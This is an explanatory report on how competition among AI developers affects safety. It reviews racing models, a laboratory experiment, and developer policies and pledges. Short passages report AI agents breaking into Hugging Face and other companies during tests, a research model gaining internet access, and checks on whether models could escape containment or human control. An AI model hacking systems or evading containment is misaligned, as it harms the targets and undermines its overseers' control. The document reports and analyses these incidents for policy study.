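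These firms would have good reason to support a rule that stopped them all, even though none would stop alone. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that AI companies that call for regulation are not necessarily acting out of public spirit. A common rule would free each of them from the pressure to sacrifice safety. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it.

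Some executives have described their position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

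Critics suspect that established companies want rules because rules keep newcomers out. The model can't be used to test this, because fewer competitors would mean both higher profits and a safer race. Whether a company supports limits that slow its own research as much as anyone else's would be better evidence of its motives.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical number, extra resources also make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, but above that number they make AGI more dangerous. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few firms.

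### How much a common rule might slow developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much three racing developers would slow down under a common rule. The model starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. When they race, each devotes 50% to this, 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers.

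Gan counts the danger both from using a capable AI model and from training a stronger one that nobody understands yet. The total danger over the whole period is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

Slowing down helps because safety research continues in the meantime. In the main version of the model, a year of this research cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

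A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces H by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, here three, and r is the loss from waiting a month, here 0.25%. π is the share of everything the developers have at stake that comes from the prize for commercial leadership, here half. κ measures how much finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning that prize. At the value used here, 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

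The first term, 0.75%, reflects an externality. A developer that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove together but bears the full loss from its own delay, so it requires three times as much safety in return. The second term, 7.5%, reflects the contest, because a month's delay could let a rival win the prize. The two terms add up to about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all three developers finish at the same time, so none falls behind and a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

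| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
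| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

If speed no longer affects who gets the prize, the gap in risk between racing and a common rule shrinks by 91%. Removing this contest after the externality has already been removed closes only 39% of the gap, because each problem makes the other worse.

One developer being careful alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that applies to all of them. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the others slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a firm's credible promise to slow down would lead its rivals to do the same. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one developer can make the others speed up if the prize is small compared with what they would keep anyway.

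Requiring more safety research lowers the risk, but developers undo part of the benefit by doing more capability research. If each must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing developers raise capability research to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

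Gan calls these numbers illustrative because the most important ones are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend 50% on capability research, then chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how much difference a common rule would make if developers raced this fast, but it can't show that they do.

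If the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, and removing the contest as the first step closes 69% of the gap. Below a risk of about 12%, no value of κ makes developers choose 50%. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

The common rule is also not necessarily best for society, because Gan chose it to maximise the developers' expected earnings. The calculation leaves out people who would benefit from better AI four years sooner, people outside the industry whom a catastrophe would harm, and foreign competitors who might ignore the rule.

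### When rivals might restrain themselves

In Gan's model, developers set their pace at the start and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

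If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can limit their pace to what safety allows without government intervention. A firm that pulled ahead would put its own profits at risk, and its rival would race to catch up. If the danger is moderate, both racing and restraint are stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do.

Restraint is harder if firms can hide what they have built. A firm can then gain a larger lead before its rival notices, which makes cheating more attractive. *Racing to Ruin* studies firms that can stop but can't restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they both stop by a definite point. If each finds out only after a delay, they may race until a disaster happens. They certainly do so if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop.

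When trust is moderate, however, faster detection can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops early. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is very fast.

These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge increases the danger. But the teams in that model choose only once, so they use knowledge to work out how much safety they must give up to win. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to check that a rival is holding back. Regulators who want developers to disclose their capabilities should therefore also consider whether those developers have any way to slow down together.

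Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes that greater danger makes firms more careful. In the earlier example with invented figures, if a catastrophe cost each firm $1,000 billion instead of $100 billion, the winner could expect to lose $560 billion and the loser $600 billion. Winning would still be $40 billion better than losing. Because the catastrophe hurts both firms equally, the size of the damage doesn't affect a firm's decision whether to race. As the possible damage grows, firms race in more situations where they expect to lose by it, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

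But the damage cancels out only if one firm's restraint doesn't change the risk. Suppose a firm that holds back gives its rival time to be more careful. If a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the firm is better off holding back only if doing so lowers the risk from 60% to below 20%. If a catastrophe costs $1,000 billion, the risk only has to fall below 56%. A worse catastrophe therefore encourages restraint if rivals respond to that restraint even slightly. Whether Tan's model or Fudenberg and Koh's better describes AI developers depends largely on whether developers can see and respond to each other's restraint.

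### When competition makes products safer or delays them

The race models leave out the risk of losing customers after an accident, which matters in most markets. Tsoy (2026) includes this risk in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the paper's model, one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

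Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. In a hypothetical example, an agency spends $1 million on training, avoids $600,000 in accident costs and takes $700,000 in profit from rivals. It gains $300,000, but the agencies together lose $400,000. Customers may still benefit from safer chatbots and lower prices. Competition for customers therefore encourages safety in this market, unlike competition for the prize in Gan's model, which discourages it.

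The supplier may spend too little, though, because the agencies pay it only part of what safer models are worth to them. A legal minimum would raise safety, but a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophes.

Competing firms may also release a product too early or too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first and perhaps release it later. A release reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. The first firm to release keeps more than half the market if its system is safe.

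This example applies the model to invented figures. A safe system earns $100 million in each of two years if one firm has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its owner $425 million. Each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and a year of testing would show for certain whether it is. If one firm releases now and the other waits, the early firm loses $5 million on average in the first year. But if both systems are safe, it keeps 70% of the market in the second year instead of 50%, which is worth $20 million. Because the two systems are similar, the chance that both are safe is 72%, so the head start is worth $14.4 million on average, which more than covers the $5 million loss and makes releasing early more profitable than waiting.

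Releasing early is also more profitable if the rival does the same, so both firms do it. Neither gets a head start, so they split the market in the first year, and each ends up $2.5 million worse off than if both had tested. If the systems were unrelated, the chance that both were safe would be only 64%, so a head start would be worth less. Similar technology therefore makes a race to the bottom more likely, and many AI products are now built on the same few models.

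Similarity between AI systems can also delay their release. If two systems are nearly identical and testing reveals little, each firm would like the other to release first and find out whether the technology is safe. Both may then wait, even when they would earn more in total by releasing immediately. Choi and colleagues find that this delay is usually better for society as a whole when an accident would do great harm.

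They also show that making a firm pay for all the harm it causes could make it too cautious, because firms don't collect all the benefits of a safe product. If customers gain a dollar for every dollar of profit, the firm should pay for half the harm. But the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one bad year, and withdrawing it wouldn't help if the first accident were irreversible.

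### How people behaved in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people choose between speed and safety. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each running a company developing a technology.

In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development for their company. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one moved it 1.5. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 more points than a safe one, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they tied.

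Depending on the group, a winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all the points from the race, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up that put language models in the same game, explains that only winners and players who tied faced this risk. Losers kept the points from each round however often they had chosen unsafe development.

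Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed modestly from the other two. The regressions suggest this group took more risks, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

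The rules help explain why even a 90% risk didn't deter people. That risk applies only to a player who never plays safe. If a rival plays safe for all nine rounds, a player who does the same shares the prize and ends with 59 points, while a player who makes a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize at a 10% risk and ends with 99 points on average.

The clearest pattern was people's response to their rivals: the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed. Some pairs may also have been more reckless than others, and in an analysis that allowed for such differences, the estimated effect was much smaller and only borderline significant.

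The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, those further behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. These choices may also reflect good strategy rather than fear, because a player who is certain to lose can choose unsafe development and gain an extra 1.4 points each round at no risk.

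The experiment also can't show that competition causes carelessness, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group that developed the technology alone. Each player risked only their own points, so the experiment didn't test how people behave when their accidents would hurt others.

### Assumptions that change the answer

Whether rivalry reduces safety depends heavily on who bears the harm. In Tsoy's model, travel agencies bear the losses from their own chatbots' mistakes, whereas in Tan's, firms lose as much from a rival's catastrophe as from their own. Tan suggests making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage. The prospect of liability would deter firms, Tan argues, even though no court could collect damages after human extinction, because firms can't tell in advance how bad a failure would be.

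The effect of competition also depends on whether buyers can observe safety. Buyers can notice a chatbot's bad advice, but it is hard for them to notice that a developer has skipped tests for a rare catastrophe, and switching to another developer may not protect them from it. Competition could therefore make the same AI system more reliable in everyday use and more dangerous in rare cases. A good record on everyday errors would then be poor evidence that a developer had an adequate safety margin against catastrophe.

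Rivalry is less dangerous when winning brings a smaller advantage. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that gained no market share by being first would have little reason to release early. In Gan's model, halving the importance of finishing early lowers the risk from racing from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the risk to 81%. Tan finds that sharing enough of the prize with the loser would remove the reason to race at a loss. Gan assumes how much finishing early matters, and the value of a few months' lead to an AI developer still has to be measured.

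## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that take their rivals' conduct into account. These policies are voluntary, and both companies have publicly changed theirs. Some evidence from reporters, outside reviewers and former staff suggests that safety margins inside these companies are thin, but developers have also slowed down to their own disadvantage.

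### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. A model has "High" capability if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of danger. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

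The April 2025 version lets OpenAI lower these requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that a careless rival would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm.

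Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the update in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on threats from advanced AI, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised a different change, the removal of required safety tests for some fine-tuned models, but was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

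The conditions make the clause safer than Marcus suggests, because OpenAI can't secretly copy a rival's cuts. But two of the conditions are weak. One requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay stricter than the rival's, which almost any safeguards would satisfy if the rival has none. The other rules out a meaningful increase in risk, but a small increase can look meaningless next to a large one. Suppose a careless release creates a 10% chance of catastrophe, and each of six other developers then relaxes its safeguards enough to add half a percentage point. Each might call its own addition negligible, but together they would add three points.

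### Reports of shorter testing

A few days before OpenAI published its new framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). OpenAI gave a partial explanation in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests that could keep up. It said experts would still do slower, deeper checks.

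Fewer days of testing could therefore result from better tools. But automated tests find only what people design them to find. For example, OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update that the company released two weeks later.

OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that developers were increasingly launching models long before publishing the promised documentation, or without publishing it at all.

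### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 24 February, no longer contains this commitment. Anthropic now promises some measures whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It has turned stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including security that could stop hackers backed by powerful states from stealing a model.

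The main reason Anthropic gave for the change was a collective action problem. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A week before the change, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying, "We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

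But Anthropic also says in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for what rivals might do, and didn't claim that any of them had already forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove they could help someone make a weapon. Laboratory studies might have given a clearer answer, but they took so long that more capable models came out before the studies finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some of the strongest security measures might be impossible for one company to build alone.

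The old commitment was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

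The earlier version started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if a rival was careless. Under the new version, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in only two cases. If it has clear evidence that no rival is close behind, it will delay until the model's risks are contained. If rivals are close and it has strong evidence that all of them are careful, it will delay until it matches their safety. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. If four careful rivals and one careless one were close behind, neither promise would apply, even though Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger in a close race.

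Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite Anthropic as a precedent for weakening their own policies. They also think a pause would have alarmed governments far more than a company reporting a high risk and carrying on. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. A very burdensome rule also gives a company a reason to deny that its model has crossed the threshold that triggers it.

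They note that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place, and that it now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. By July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### What reviewers and former staff reported in 2026

In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

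If METR is right, safety margins can shrink even if developers don't cut any safety tests. When a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, its safety is little evidence that a more capable successor will be safe, so safeguards have to improve to keep the same margin. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. These findings don't show that Anthropic is less careful than developers that share less with reviewers.

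Other researchers say that companies use models internally before their safeguards are ready. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September that some internal models hadn't gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Both leading companies have admitted to cases of this. OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off during a test in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that ran without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions.

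Developers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards during a test. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because testers can't tell whether a model could write an attack program if it refuses to try. This justifies removing refusals but doesn't excuse weak containment. OpenAI's monitoring also failed to flag what its agents were doing. Chan thought missing safeguards might have contributed to some recent incidents, but didn't link them to a specific case.

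Several former employees of these companies have been harsher. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) mentions a series of former employees, including some from Google DeepMind, who say the companies don't take safety seriously enough.

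These people know things that outsiders don't, and Robinson's old job makes his criticism hard to dismiss. But staff who are satisfied with their employer's safety work have less reason to resign or talk to reporters, so resignations can't show how common such views are. A broken culture can also have causes other than competition.

### When developers slowed down

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice without waiting for its rivals. According to Axios, it announced a two-week pause on 18 August 2026 in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

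OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the controls that followed. Frontier training no longer has live internet access, and OpenAI continually uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe, and reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

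The pauses show that a leading developer can stop briefly while its rivals continue, but not that it could withstand a long pause. In Gan's model, an 11-day delay would lower a developer's odds against a rival by only about 3%. The September pause also came after the model had gained access, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI handles an accident than of how much it invests in preventing one.

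Several Chinese companies have recently become more careful too. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Zhipu carried out security reviews, then released the weights of GLM 5.3 (the numbers needed to run the model) in stages. Tencent published an 81-page safety document with tests by outside evaluators, and DeepSeek paid a third party to check whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.

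Alibaba kept its more powerful model closed, though that also lets it charge for access. These cases are recent exceptions. In an analysis that Thorbecke cites, only about 31 of 857 model releases since 2021 (3.6%) came with a safety report from the developer.

A reputation for safety can be worth money. Suppose a pause costs a developer $100 million in delayed sales, while a public accident would cost it $1 billion in cancelled contracts. The pause pays for itself if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 10 percentage points. But customers can punish only the accidents they hear about, so this incentive is weaker for problems that stay inside the company.

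Competition for reputation could even raise standards. Anthropic hoped its first safety policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. However, adopting a policy is easier than keeping to it when it requires a long delay.

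AI developers still have very large financial incentives to move fast. Mills (2026) writes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that investors will expect steadily better models. Mills also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend over $7 trillion on expanding AI in the next five years.

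### Why this doesn't show that competition was the cause

Competition could explain nearly everything these companies did, including the pauses, but so could other things.

| What happened | How competition could explain it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI may relax its rules if a rival is careless | It doesn't want to lose customers to that rival | Its safeguards would prevent less harm |
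| OpenAI reportedly shortened its tests | It wanted to release models before its rivals | Automated tests take less time |
| Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause | It feared falling behind | It couldn't tell when a model had crossed a threshold |
| Companies ran tests with safeguards off | They were in a hurry | Refusals hide what a model can do |
| OpenAI paused training | It wanted to keep its customers' trust | It feared a worse accident |

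We can't separate these explanations because there is no frontier developer without rivals to compare against. A monopolist might have behaved in much the same way, since it would still have wanted a return on its investment, and Anthropic would have had just as much trouble with ambiguous tests if it had no rivals.

The companies' statements about their motives don't settle the question. Anthropic sounds better if it blames careless rivals than if it says that pausing would cost too much. Many critics also have a reason to stress the race, because they want governments to slow it down. Amodei's remark about commercial pressure is stronger evidence because it was embarrassing, but he didn't say that this pressure had led to any particular decision.

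AI also became much more capable over the same period. In 2023 language models mostly answered questions in a chat window, and by 2026 they could browse the web, write and run programs, and break into other companies' computers. More capable models cause more serious accidents even if developers are as careful as before. They also make old safety rules obsolete, so developers would have had to revise some of them even without competition.

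Researchers in other fields have been better able to isolate the effect of competition, because they could compare people who faced rivals with people who did similar work under less pressure.

### Races to publish protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and teams usually can't see how far their rivals have got. The teams deposit their structures in a shared database, which scores how well each one fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure the quality of the work separately from its importance.

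They estimated each protein's scientific potential from facts known before the research began, such as how many papers had already been written about it. Then they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of estimated potential with those at the 10th. Teams working on the high-potential proteins were 60% more likely to be in a race to publish. They finished about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took almost two years, and the quality of their structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of this size would move a structure of median quality to about the 24th percentile.

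Hill and Stein adjusted for the size and complexity of the proteins, since important proteins might be harder to work on, and the estimated drop in quality shrank by only 10%. Individual scientists also did lower-quality work on their high-potential projects than on their other ones.

The best comparison is with publicly funded groups whose mission was to map as many proteins as possible. Only 19% of their structures led to a published paper, compared with 83% for other teams, so they had much less reason to race. In these groups, quality fell less steeply as a project's potential rose. If high-potential projects had lower quality only because they were more difficult, quality should have fallen about as steeply for everyone. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers expected on a project. Those who expected more said they would work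 faster and do fewer quality checks.

AI developers also work partly in secret and gain from being first, so this is fairly good evidence that they would skip some checks too, though it doesn't show how many. The pressure to rush could be much stronger for developers, because coming second might lose them billions of dollars, while a scientist who comes second just gets less credit. But a developer may also lose billions if its product fails, a risk that a scientist who publishes a blurry structure usually doesn't face.

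The greatest difference is whether the damage can be repaired. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Developers can similarly fix a chatbot that gives bad advice, but nobody could redo the work after an irreversible catastrophe.

### Garages that compete for drivers

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want to pass, and a garage that passes them may win their repair business for years. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages to see whether those with more rivals nearby were more lenient.

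Garages with more nearby competitors passed a slightly higher share of cars. Each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since about 7% of cars failed, a garage with one more rival passed about one more in every 100 cars that should have failed. Earlier studies in several places had estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of such cars, so most of the cheating would happen without the extra competitor. The first nearby rival had about three times the average effect.

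Bennett and colleagues also studied facilities that didn't compete for customers because they tested only the vehicles of a particular fleet. Their pass rates didn't rise when more facilities were nearby. Among garages open to the public, new ones responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. The new garages had few loyal customers, and they couldn't attract drivers with a discount because the state fixed the price of a test.

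AI developers can cut prices instead of safeguards, which might make competition less harmful to safety. A business that buys an AI system also bears some of the harm if the system misbehaves, whereas a driver benefits from a false pass on an emissions test while other people breathe the pollution. The emissions case is more like AI dangers that fall mostly on outsiders, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. Customers who never ask about weapons would gain little from stricter safeguards, and might leave if those safeguards also blocked legitimate work.

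More competition doesn't always produce more misconduct. In *Competition and Misconduct* (2023), Thanassoulis finds in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. The first condition offers limited reassurance about AI, because only a few companies train frontier models. The second might help, because an engineer may be more reluctant to release a model that has just explained how to make a nerve agent than to skip one of 50 routine tests.

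Among the cars, the effect of competition depended on how easily mechanics could manipulate the test. It appeared in models from before 2001 but was close to zero in newer cars, which faced a stricter procedure. Anthropic says its evaluations often can't settle whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds, which makes the thresholds more like the older test. When the results are unclear, a developer under competitive pressure could decide that its model hasn't crossed the threshold without breaking any rule, though Anthropic says it has applied the stricter safeguards in those cases.

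## Whether agreements, law and redistribution can restrain competition

The New York garages hardly responded to competition when the emissions test was difficult to manipulate, so better rules can apparently limit the damage from competition. Optimists about AI expect governments to keep writing better rules, as they did for child labour, river pollution and aircraft safety. Pessimists expect competition to weaken governments too, as companies lobby them and they face pressure to keep up with rivals abroad. Critch and Shulman, for example, disagree more about whether governments would act in time than about markets.

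### What six companies promised at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

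1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

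The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord states no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it only "morally binding". The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan doubts it will slow the race.

The signatories and the White House drew different conclusions from the accord. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text mentions that laws might follow.

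Companies only partly kept an earlier set of promises they made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also score zero. Such silence is still a problem for an agreement meant to reassure rivals, because they can't respond to precautions they don't know about. The new accord's auditors may not solve this problem, because they report to the company's own board.

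### The calls for a slower pace

Two weeks before the signing, leaders of four of these companies had called for deliberately slowing the improvement of the best models, which the accord leaves out. Amodei proposed it in an essay, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Some of their staff had gone further in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier": "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

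None of the leaders offered to slow down alone. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks each company fears that the others would take advantage if it did, and that investors add to the pressure. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay. A July letter on slowing AI asked for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

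Trump answered, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* connects this to his concern that safety rules could help China. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

The larger the American lead, the less a slowdown would help China. If American developers are six months ahead and then work at half speed, Chinese developers working at full speed will catch up after a year. If the Chinese developers learn partly by imitating American models, they will slow down too and take longer. So the United States could probably slow down for a while without an agreement and still stay ahead, but a long slowdown would need China's cooperation.

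### Whether safety rules protect big companies

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because rules hurt cheaper competitors. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* objects to Amodei's proposal to let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. It compares the proposal to letting drug companies design the approval process for the generic drugs that undercut them. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights erode their commercial advantage.

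Fixed costs make this a reasonable worry. A $2 million audit costs a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.4% of that revenue, but it costs a company with $10 million 20%. Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies, as New York has done. A power to block releases is harder to design fairly, because a small company can also build a dangerous model, and nobody can recall its weights once people have downloaded them.

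The slowdown Amodei calls for would also bind Anthropic, but holding every company to the same speed keeps the leaders ahead. A company can therefore benefit from a rule that makes everyone safer, so its motives are weak evidence of whether the rule is good.

### What the state laws change

Three American states have passed laws that carry penalties or legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start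 of 2027. It is the first to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

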